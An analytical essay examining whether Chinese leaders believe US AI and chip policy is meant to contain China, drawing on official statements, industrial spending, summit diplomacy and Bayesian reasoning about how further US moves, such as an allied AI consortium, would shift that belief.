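Xi also seems to have meant the accusation for Chinese listeners. China Daily printed an English version of the report below the Chinese one, and it leaves the accusation out. So does an English release from the state broadcaster, which the Australian news agency AAP (2023) carried. If Xi had mainly wanted to put pressure on Washington, his officials would probably have made sure the English versions included it. Foreign correspondents still found it within hours, so nobody was hiding it.

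Those listeners had reason to be unhappy, because China's economy had grown by only 3% in 2022. Xi had come to reassure private companies and ask them to do more for technological self-reliance. Foreign hostility was a convenient explanation for a bad year and a good reason to work harder. Xi also mentioned Covid outbreaks and a weakening economy, so he didn't blame everything on foreigners.

Qin Gang, the new foreign minister, made a similar accusation at a press conference the next day. He said that what Washington called competition was really all-round containment and suppression, and a zero-sum game. The New York Times' *China's Leader, With Rare Bluntness, Blames U.S. Containment for Troubles* (2023) reports him saying that it was impossible for China not to fight back. Qin's remarks add little to the evidence about what Chinese leaders believe. A foreign minister who contradicted Xi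 a day later would have lost his job, so Qin would have said much the same whatever he privately thought.

### Accusations about AI

Later complaints were more specific. In January 2025 the foreign ministry objected that the diffusion rule sorted countries into tiers and so denied developing countries, including China, their right to technological progress. The ministry was accusing the US of holding others back, but it presented this as a grievance of the developing world, where many governments also faced caps on the chips they could buy. Presenting it that way was good diplomacy whether or not anyone in the ministry thought the rule was aimed at China.

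In spring 2026 a senior official said that China must "withstand any containment or suppression" as it built its own AI industry. Semafor's *China doubles down on pledge for AI self-reliance* (2026) quotes the remark but doesn't name the official. The wording is about being prepared, and a government can prepare for "any" containment without having concluded that it is already happening.

The commerce ministry has been the most active accuser on AI. In July 2026 American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies for "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers. The ministry called this typical "AI hegemonism", according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distillation, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The ministry replied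 the next evening that the advisory was further proof of technological hegemony and a monopoly on compute, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美指中企蒸馏AI模型 中国商务部：动用国家力量维护科技霸权算力垄断*.

Both statements also contain an offer. In July the ministry noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open-source models, and it urged the US to listen to such "rational" voices. In September it said that the two presidents had agreed to official talks on AI, and that China was willing to hold them on equal terms. It also warned that China would take countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to contain and suppress Chinese AI companies. If the ministry were certain that the US had a fixed plan to do this, it would have little reason to make the warning conditional. Its officials seem to think that Americans disagree with each other and that some of them can be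 persuaded. But they could also believe in containment and still look for allies among American companies.

### Chen Yixin's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of China's internet regulator. He describes AI as the field where countries now compete hardest over technology, and as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He quotes Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing AI, and calls for the state to mobilise the whole country's resources.

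The Russian outlet The Insider, relaying The Washington Post, quotes China's intelligence chief as writing that "some countries" exploit their lead in AI and restrict others' access to advanced technology in the name of national security. He also accused them of trying to monopolise industry standards and build closed ecosystems, according to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* notes that he named no country, but few readers would have doubted that he meant the United States.

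But this was only one of five risks on Chen's list, and he gave more prominence to "hostile forces" using AI to spread political rumours and wage what he called cognitive warfare against the Chinese public. He also worried about attacks on infrastructure. Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, citing AFP, reports that he singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber as grave dangers to China's critical systems because they are very good at finding flaws in software. He concluded from the war between the US and Iran that the side with better technology now has the advantage on the battlefield, and that China should therefore become independent in key technologies, including advanced chips.

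Chen's job as security minister is to look for threats, so he may well be more suspicious than his colleagues. Still, the article suggests that his fears go beyond containment. He is less worried about the US holding back China's economy than about it turning Chinese people against their government, which is closer to regime change. If his colleagues agree, premise 1 understates how hostile they think the US is. It also directs attention to the wrong thing, because a leadership that fears for its survival will care about what foreign AI systems can do to it as well as which chips it can buy.

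### The reaction to Amodei's proposal

A day before Chen's article appeared, Dario Amodei published an essay that asked AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the party's main newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. In an editorial quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the newspaper said the true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development" and to shut China out of AI governance.

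The Global Times treated Amodei's call for restraint as an attack, and it was right on at least one point, that his plan was meant to leave China further behind. Amodei wanted the US to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that these steps "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. The slowdown he proposed was for everyone, but the measures against China came first. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) summarises the editorial as saying that the plan was to strangle China's development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate with Beijing about slowing down.

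A Chinese reader didn't need to believe in a general American conspiracy to dislike this, so the reaction is weaker evidence for a fixed belief than it first appears. A proposal for restraint with no measures against China would have been a better test.

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder than the tabloid. He said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only get in the way of sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should develop it together. He didn't accuse Amodei of containment in the remarks reported by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, but Mejor Informado's *Contraproducente* says he found Amodei's warnings about China counterproductive.

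Two reports made the official reaction sound stronger than it was. Stan (2026) wrote in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. Those words closely match the ministry's statement on distillation, released three days before the essay, so the quotation probably comes from that statement. The Insider wrote that Chen had linked the slowdown proposal to American export controls, but Bloomberg found no mention of the proposal in his article. Without these two reports, the claim that the government itself saw the proposal as containment depends mostly on the Global Times, a tabloid that has official backing but is usually shriller than the ministries.

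The most extreme interpretation appeared in the Global Times on 16 September. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi interviewed Chinese experts who said that the American supporters and opponents of a slowdown only appeared to disagree. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running", and that officials who refused to slow down wanted to preserve American hegemony.

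If calling for a slowdown is evidence of containment, refusing one should be evidence against it, because a belief that every possible outcome supports doesn't depend on the outcomes. The experts' reasoning is partly defensible because they relied on what the two camps had in common. Amodei, Johnson and Trump all said that America must stay ahead of China. It would have been sensible to become more confident because of that agreement, but it is better evidence that Americans want to keep a lead than that they want to weaken China in general.

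### What the statements can prove

A Chinese official might accuse the US of containment because he believes it. He might also want to mobilise people at home, or at least have someone to blame. Or he might be bargaining, since a government that can present itself as the victim has a stronger claim to concessions. Xi could easily have had all three reasons. Bargaining is the easiest to detect, because it needs a foreign audience and usually comes with a demand, as it did in both commerce ministry statements.

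Mobilisation is harder to separate from belief, because Chinese leaders could say the same thing to the same domestic audience for either purpose. In *China's Response to American-led "Containment and Suppression"*, Ryan Hass (2023), an American China specialist who has worked in the White House, gives several domestic reasons for the party's growing stress on security. They include the disappointing recovery after Covid and record youth unemployment. He also cites the scholar Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who thinks Xi is obsessed with protecting the party's authority against every possible challenge. A leader like that would often talk about foreign threats under almost any American policy.

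This gives a rough ranking of the evidence. English-language editorials in the Global Times are the weakest, since the newspaper would print them whatever the leaders believed. Ministry statements are a little better because officials have to live with the consequences, but much of their content is bargaining. Chinese-language speeches to domestic audiences come next, and Xi's March 2023 speech is the best of these. Texts that officials never meant outsiders to see are better still, and actions that require sacrifice are the strongest evidence.

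Few internal texts are available. The most famous is Document No. 9, which the party's leadership circulated to officials in April 2013 and which leaked soon afterwards. It warned that "Western anti-China forces" were trying to spread ideas such as constitutional democracy and press freedom in China. It was not written for foreigners, so it was not a bargaining move. But the leadership did want to discipline lower officials, and describing a frightening enemy would have helped with that. The document is also about ideology, not chips. It shows that fear of Western subversion was part of internal party language long before the US had a substantial AI policy, and Chen's 2026 article repeats much of that language.

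Private conversations are the nearest substitute for direct evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Hass reports that in 2023 a senior Chinese scholar, whom officials regularly consult on policy, said Beijing felt it was under hostile American-led pressure meant to damage China's image and suppress its rise. Hass heard similar frustrations in unofficial meetings with Chinese scholars that year. These scholars know that what they say will reach Washington, so they may be less candid than they would be among themselves. But their accounts fit the public statements, and Hass found no sign that Beijing expected relations to improve and thought it was playing for time.

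Propaganda may also have become belief. If officials have to repeat for years that the US is containing China, those who doubt it will tend to keep quiet or lose their jobs, and the next generation of leaders will come from those who believe it. Those leaders could then sincerely hold a view that was first promoted to mobilise support.

### Self-reliance, Nvidia and Manus

If Chinese leaders really think the US wants to cut China off from advanced technology, they should be willing to pay a lot to protect themselves. They have been. The best-known part of the effort is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which invests state money in Chinese chip companies. It has raised money three times:

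| Phase of the Big Fund | Capital (yuan) | Share of that year's Chinese GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 139 billion | 0.22% |
| 2019 | about 204 billion | 0.21% |
| 2024 | about 344 billion | 0.26% |

The total is about 690 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. This leaves out tax breaks, cheap loans and local subsidies, so the real cost is higher. Some of the money was wasted. In 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators arrested or questioned several people who had managed the fund, but in 2024 the government raised its largest sum so far.

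This shows that China's leaders think dependence is dangerous, but a government can think so without believing it is being contained. China spent more than $400 billion on imported chips in 2022, and any industrial planner would like to keep some of that money at home. The US set aside more than $50 billion for its own chip industry that year, and the European Union announced a similar programme. Both were worried about shortages and about relying on Taiwan, not about being contained.

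Even if fear of the US is the main motive, spending on self-reliance is insurance, and people insure themselves against things they think are unlikely. If losing access to American chips would cost China ten times as much as building its own industry, and that industry would prevent the whole loss, then building it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cutoff is above 10%. A leader who is nearly certain of a cutoff and one who puts the chance at one in five would both start the same programme. The spending therefore suggests a minimum for how likely Chinese leaders think a cutoff is, but it doesn't show that they are as convinced of American hostility as the low-provocation argument requires.

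More surprisingly, Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips even after the US eased its restrictions and allowed some sales. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing steered them away from the H20 on security grounds, and later from the H200. In September 2025 regulators reportedly also told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Developers had to use slower processors or rent compute abroad, so the policy hurt the industry it was supposed to help.

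The refusal makes sense if Chinese leaders think the US wants to keep China dependent. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that regulators had turned against the H20 after remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that some senior Chinese leaders found insulting. Lutnick had said on television that the US sold China only its fourth-best chips and that he too wanted Chinese developers "addicted". This is one of the few cases in which a statement about American motives seems to have changed Beijing's actions as well as its rhetoric.

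Beijing's refusal of the H20 has other explanations, though. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia loses them, and they have supporters in government. Members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, which made Chinese worries about hidden features more plausible. Refusing the H20 was also a way to press for a better chip, and Washington later offered the H200. Nor did Beijing refuse everything, since Nvidia was still selling billions of dollars' worth of licensed chips to China in autumn 2026. Protectionism explains this mix of refusals and purchases at least as well as a deep conviction that the US aims to contain China.

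The third case is Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it at the end of 2025, and the Chinese authorities blocked the deal in spring 2026. Semafor took this as a sign that Beijing increasingly wants to keep its best intellectual property and do without foreign suppliers. The drawback is that Chinese founders now have one less way to sell their companies, and investors will take this into account.

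But governments often stop foreigners from buying companies they consider strategic. In 2017 President Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice, an American chipmaker, even though the US wasn't afraid of being contained. Beijing may also have wanted to stop other start-ups from moving to Singapore to escape its control, or to have something to trade at the next summit. On its own, the Manus decision would be consistent with almost any view of American intentions. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by Mejor Informado, says each country wants to make sure the other can't use technology to choke it, which fits all three cases.

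Each case has a different rival explanation. Protectionism explains the rejection of Nvidia's H20 and much of the Big Fund, but not the Manus case, because Manus wasn't competing with a protected Chinese supplier. The wish to keep intellectual property at home explains the Manus case but not the rejection of the H20. Fear of American leverage would explain all of them, which counts in its favour, but Chinese leaders could fear that the US might use its leverage to contain China without believing that it is already doing so.

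### Public opinion and dissenting scholars

In spring 2016, the Pew Research Center interviewed 3,154 adults in mainland China face to face and asked whether the US accepted that China would eventually match its power or was trying to prevent this. *Chinese Public Sees More Powerful Role in World, Names U.S. as Top Threat* (Pew, 2016) reported that 52% chose prevention and 29% chose acceptance. About half of the public already believed in something like containment more than six years before the chip rules, and before Trump had won an election.

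The other half disagreed or weren't sure. That is a surprisingly large share for a country whose state media had warned about American hostility for decades. The survey predates the trade war and the chip controls, which very likely changed opinion. It also doesn't measure what leaders think. Leaders have intelligence reports that the public lacks, and the public gets much of its information from media that leaders control, so high agreement in such a survey may partly reflect effective propaganda.

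Chinese experts who disagree with the official view seldom say so directly. They usually accept that the US is hostile and question China's response. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University who has served in the advisory body that Xi addressed in 2023, argued in a Chinese journal in 2022 that a country that pursues absolute security will end up less secure, because it will spend too much and frighten others. He didn't deny the threat, but a leadership that followed his advice would react to it much less strongly.

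Even the experts quoted in the Global Times disagree about American motives. In the newspaper's report on Amodei, which People's Daily Online also carried, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributed Amodei's proposals largely to competition from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher and former colleague of Amodei, pointed out that frightening descriptions of AI raise the value of AI companies. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, was closer to the official line, but said Amodei spoke for "some in the US", including certain officials, who wanted to contain China's AI. The commerce ministry made a similar point about distillation when it accused Washington of tying the interests of particular companies to national security.

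If Chinese officials think American policy comes from a company lobbying against its competitors, rather than from an effort to contain China, they may expect the policy to change when different companies influence the president. The experts may have offered greed as a motive only because it was the most embarrassing thing to say about Amodei. Still, they felt free to say it in a party newspaper, which suggests that officials in Beijing are allowed to consider explanations other than containment. The lack of louder dissent proves very little, because an academic who publicly defended American export controls would be taking a serious risk.

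### When the belief formed

The belief that the US is trying to contain China is older than American AI policy. In 2012 Kenneth Lieberthal, an American scholar and former official, and Wang Jisi, one of China's leading experts on the US, published *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust*. Wang, who wrote the Chinese half, reported a strong belief in China that the US wanted above all to keep its dominance, and would therefore try to stop rising powers, especially China, from improving their position. At the time, Chinese companies could still buy almost any commercial chip they wanted.

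The drive for self-reliance also began early. Beijing set up the Big Fund in 2014 and published its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, a year later. The plan aimed for China to make 70% of its core components and basic materials at home by 2025. As a share of GDP, the first phase of the Big Fund was about as large as the second and not much smaller than the third. If the 2022 controls had first convinced Chinese leaders that they needed their own chips, the third phase should have been much larger than the earlier two.

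The United States had already restricted China's access to processors for supercomputers. In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, saying that their machines were used in work on nuclear weapons, and Intel couldn't supply the processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In April 2016 Xi said that relying on others for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. That June, Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine built with Chinese processors, became the world's fastest computer.

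In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years because it had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks, which made the danger of that dependence obvious. Trump agreed to help after Xi asked him to, and the ban ended in July once ZTE had paid a large fine. The episode was better evidence of China's vulnerability than of an American intention to contain it, since ZTE had broken American law and a government set on containment wouldn't have rescued it.

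The Huawei case was harder to explain as something other than containment. The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for the company with American technology. American diplomats also pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. There were legal charges and real security worries here too, but this time Washington didn't relent, and the target was China's most successful technology company. Xi's accusation of March 2023 covered the years from October 2017. The ZTE and Huawei cases and the trade war tariffs took up most of that period, and the chip rules came only in its last few months.

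Xi's report to the October 2022 party congress is another clue. Hass notes that it was the first such report to devote a separate section to national security, which Xi called "the bedrock of national rejuvenation". Xi delivered it nine days after BIS announced the chip rules, but party officials spend months drafting these reports, so the new emphasis can hardly have been a response to the rules.

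Earlier US measures had mostly targeted particular companies and institutions that the US accused of specific offences. The October 2022 chip rules applied to a whole country and to the technology that would soon matter most. They gave Chinese leaders who already suspected containment much better evidence than the ZTE ban had, and they took away the doubters' best counterexamples. The belief about AI policy in premise 1 is probably an old belief about American power that Chinese leaders extended to AI after 2022.

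## Whether that belief can still change

Premise 2 of the low-provocation argument holds that Chinese leaders are so sure of American containment that one more hostile act will barely affect them. This is plausible because the belief is more than a decade old. But people can hold a belief for a long time without being certain of it, and relations between Trump and Xi were warm enough in 2026 that Beijing may not be certain.

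### How much one more signal moves a belief

Under Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a new American act multiplies their prior odds that the US wants to contain China by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times likelier the act is if the US wants to contain China than if it doesn't.

Suppose Washington does something that a government seeking containment would be three times as likely to do as one that isn't. (The numbers here are illustrative.) An official who thought containment 30% likely starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 1.29, or a probability of 56%, which is a rise of 26 points. A colleague who already thought it 85% likely goes from odds of 5.67 to 17, which raises his probability by only 9 points, to 94%.

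A second act of the same strength would take the colleague from 94% to 98%, and a third would add about one point more. This is the most convincing version of Premise 2, because it doesn't require Chinese leaders to be stubborn or paranoid. After the Huawei listing and four years of chip rules, they may have little left to learn from another American measure.

Founding a consortium might also be weaker evidence of containment than a three-to-one ratio, because a government that only wanted to build AGI safely, or to stay ahead, could found one too. If a government pursuing containment is only 1.5 times as likely to found one as a government that isn't, the colleague's 85% rises to 89.5%.

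But percentages can make a change near 100% look smaller than it is. In the three-to-one case, the colleague's doubt falls from 15% to under 6%. If he has been arguing for restraint because the US might not be hostile, the probability his argument relies on has fallen by nearly two thirds.

### When a small rise is enough

A small rise in Beijing's belief that the US is trying to contain China can still change its behaviour a lot if the rise crosses a threshold. Beijing might, for example, be considering a drastic step such as cutting off rare earths permanently. The step brings a benefit *B* if the US is trying to contain China and a loss *C* if it isn't. If Beijing puts the probability of containment at *p*, the step is worth taking when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *C* is nine times *B*, the threshold is 90%.

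The colleague crosses that threshold when he moves from 85% to 94%. The first official moves much further, from 30% to 56%, but still wouldn't act. With the weaker likelihood ratio of 1.5, the colleague would reach only 89.5%, just below the threshold, so the outcome can depend on details that nobody in Washington could measure.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows where such thresholds lie. There may also be many of them, one for each policy and each faction, in which case Beijing's behaviour would change more gradually than in the example. A different measure might also trigger the drastic step first. If the affiliates rule returned in January 2027 and pushed Beijing past 90%, a consortium founded the next year wouldn't be the cause.

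Premise 2 also leaves out how much harm the US could do. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states band together against the most threatening state, which isn't always the most powerful one. How threatening a state looks depends on its total power, its proximity, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Only the last is about intentions, and the other three are about capabilities. American planners worry more about North Korea's nuclear weapons than about Britain's larger arsenal because of intentions. But they would also worry more about North Korea if it doubled its arsenal, even if they had learned nothing new about its intentions.

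Walt gave no formula, but a simple one multiplies the belief that the US is hostile by the harm it could do. If the present harm is set at 1, the colleague's 85% belief gives a perceived threat of 0.85. If a consortium raises his belief to 94.4% and doubles the harm, the perceived threat becomes 0.944 × 2, or 1.89. Doubling the harm alone would raise it to 1.70, so the doubling accounts for about four fifths of the increase.

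Premise 2 could therefore be completely true, with the belief not moving at all, and the consortium would still double the perceived threat.

This result depends heavily on the assumed doubling. If a consortium increased the possible harm by only a tenth, the threat would rise to 1.04, and the change in belief would account for more than half of the increase. A defender of the low-provocation argument can also say that Beijing already counts an American AGI in its estimate of the harm, because American companies are trying to build one anyway. We can't tell from the firmness of Beijing's belief whether pooling allied chips, electricity and researchers would add much to that harm, because that depends on capabilities.

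### Why settled images last

The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision-makers fit new information into the image they already have of another state. They read ambiguous acts as confirming that image and find special reasons for acts that plainly contradict it. Officials therefore don't apply Bayes' rule with fixed likelihood ratios.

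A well-known case is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed Dulles's public statements in 1962 and found that when Dulles thought the Soviet Union was behaving less aggressively, he attributed this to weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviets hardly improved. When Moscow announced large troop cuts in 1956, Dulles didn't take them as a sign of good faith.

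Beijing's reaction to the H20 was similar. An offer to sell chips should have counted as evidence against containment, but Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" gave Beijing a hostile explanation for it. Suppose a friendly act is three times as likely from a US that doesn't want containment as from one that does. An observer who can always find a hostile explanation may treat it as only 1.1 times as likely, and his belief in containment then falls from 85% to about 84%.

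Jervis didn't think this was always irrational. A scientist who gave up a well-tested theory after every odd result would make little progress. The mistake is to count evidence as support for one's own theory when it fits a rival theory equally well. Chinese officials who make this mistake will have become more confident that US policy is containment than the evidence warrants, which makes premise 2 more plausible as a description of them.

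Two of Jervis's other suggestions support the premise less. He thought that contradictory evidence is more likely to change an image when it arrives all at once, since people can explain away small pieces one at a time. A relaxed licence followed months later by a postponed rule might therefore have no effect, while a large package of such measures might have some. He also thought that governments tend to see other governments as more unified and deliberate than they are. If Beijing saw Washington that way, it would treat every American measure as evidence of a single hostile intent, but several signs in 2026 suggested that it didn't see Washington that way.

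### From Busan to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed on the trade truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. They then met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they decided to create a joint Board of Trade, which began work in late September, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed on the AI dialogue and on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

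The two sides also have a new phrase for the relationship they are trying to build, "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear arms control, strategic stability means that neither side would gain by striking first. In a speech reported in Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called the phrase an important consensus between the two presidents. They agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for it, according to the Chinese readout quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The US had not published its own readout when CNA wrote.

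All of this could have happened without Chinese leaders changing their minds. Even a government certain of containment would want a truce, because a truce postpones new controls and gives it time to build its own chips. Praise is also easy to give, and Xi's tone can change much faster than his beliefs. He told Trump that his efforts for the relationship would "go down in history", but in 2023 he accused the US of all-round containment.

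Xi's conduct just before the Shenzhen meeting is more informative. The US released the remote-access rule on 16 November, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. On 18 November, Xi was waiting on the red carpet. The Chinese readout didn't mention chips, and within a week Beijing had extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports.

One explanation is premise 2, that Chinese leaders learned nothing from the rule that they didn't already believe. Another is that they blamed the rule on part of the administration rather than on the president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, takes the second view. She told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that Chinese officials think divisions within the administration are driving the latest restrictions. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing still sees Trump as a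 check on harder-line voices in Washington.

Beijing could see signs of division in Washington over chip limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, according to American press reports, and when reporters asked about the divisions, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan told CNA that the dispute looked more like a struggle between two camps than a wider confrontation with China.

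If Chinese leaders see it this way, their belief in containment is partly a forecast of who will win arguments in Washington, and that forecast can change quickly. For example, an official might be certain that the hawks want containment but think they have only a 60% chance of getting it while Trump is president. An election or a resignation could change that estimate more than another chip rule would.

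That weakens premise 2, because nobody could blame a consortium on a faction. The president would have to commit the country to it, allied governments would have to sign an agreement, and Congress would probably have to pay for part of it. Beijing might conclude that the president, whom it had counted on to restrain the hawks, had joined them.

This is still an inference from outside analysts' comments, and none of them speaks for the Chinese leadership. If Beijing does value Trump as a check on the hawks, it must also think the hawks need checking. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest of the year's meetings between the two presidents, but he didn't expect it to alter "the fundamental choices the US has made to engage in strategic competition". He told NDTV that China should not harbour excessive illusions about summits. He told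 The Straits Times that the competition couldn't easily be changed, but that the two countries should keep domestic politics from taking the relationship hostage.

Zhu spoke of competition, not containment, which may matter because Qin Gang insisted in 2023 that the two were really the same. But Zhu's remarks suggest a way to reconcile the evidence. Chinese experts appear to have a settled view of the direction of American policy but a much less settled view of how far and how fast it will go. Premise 2 is probably true of the direction and false of the extent and speed. Beijing would learn little from a consortium about whether the US wants to stay ahead, but quite a lot about what the US is prepared to do to stay there.

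The second view may also be getting harder to change. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats want to seriously consider enforcing or reinstating strict controls on AI chips. He told CNA that he expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January. In early December three American agencies warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with US export controls. China's commerce ministry replied by accusing Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

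Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that no longer need the presidents to settle every dispute. Until then, any Chinese confidence in the US depends largely on the current US president, who has two years left in office.

### The AI dialogue

The dialogue on AI would be the most relevant of those institutions. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first in that format, but American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later BIS issued its controls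 on chipmaking equipment and memory. Since the US has tightened controls alongside AI talks before, new talks are weak evidence of whether Beijing thinks the controls will end.

At the September summit the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They didn't entirely agree on what they were discussing. The White House said the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI. The ministry did take the talks seriously, and its spokesman called them "integral" to the relationship of strategic stability (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

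The incident channel has no start date, and the governments haven't said which incidents would count or what they would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

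A channel like this could work even if both governments were certain of the other's hostility. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they still saw each other as adversaries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA that talks could help the two governments understand AI risks and build some confidence. But he also thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

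The next round of the dialogue was due in November 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected it "by November". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th and said that both sides had confirmed it. On the 24th, the Chinese magazine Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still described the meeting as set for November.

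By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the AI meeting had taken place. The Chinese commerce ministry had announced the farm talks of 23 and 24 November the day after they ended, so the AI meeting was probably delayed, though the two sides could have held it quietly.

They may also have decided that their conversations in Shenzhen were enough. Before the APEC summit, Bessent said the US would use it to discuss with China the incident channel and methods for testing AI models. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said that AI should always stay under human control, which is similar but is a general principle,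 not a military commitment.

If the meeting was delayed, it isn't clear who was responsible. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in the US and didn't know whom to talk to. That would be a different problem from a fixed belief in American hostility, and a change of personnel in Washington might solve it.

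### Whether reassurance could work

The Bayesian argument for premise 2 also implies that reassuring evidence would move a confident believer more than equally strong bad news, which is awkward for people who rely on the argument. Suppose the US did something three times likelier from a government that did not want containment than from one that did. The colleague who was 85% sure would divide his odds of 5.67 by 3 and fall 20 points, to 65%. Equally strong evidence of containment would raise him by only 9 points, because someone close to certainty has little room to become surer.

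If Beijing's belief that US AI policy is containment barely rises only because it is already near the top, a consortium could still do harm by displacing reassurance. An official's belief that might have fallen to 65% would instead rise to 94%. That 29-point difference is about three times the provocation that the argument was meant to minimise.

An advocate of the low-provocation argument can avoid this by saying that Chinese leaders' belief can't change, not just that it is nearly settled. On this view, they explain away good news as they did with the H20, so there was never any reassurance to lose. This position is consistent, but it needs more evidence than people usually give for premise 2. It also fits poorly with the way Beijing distinguishes between Trump and the hawks and makes some of its warnings to Washington conditional.

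The escalation side's argument also has a gap. Showing that a consortium would strengthen Beijing's belief, or that no American act could strengthen it further, doesn't show that any act could weaken it. People who say a consortium would waste a chance to win Beijing's trust need separate evidence that the chance exists.

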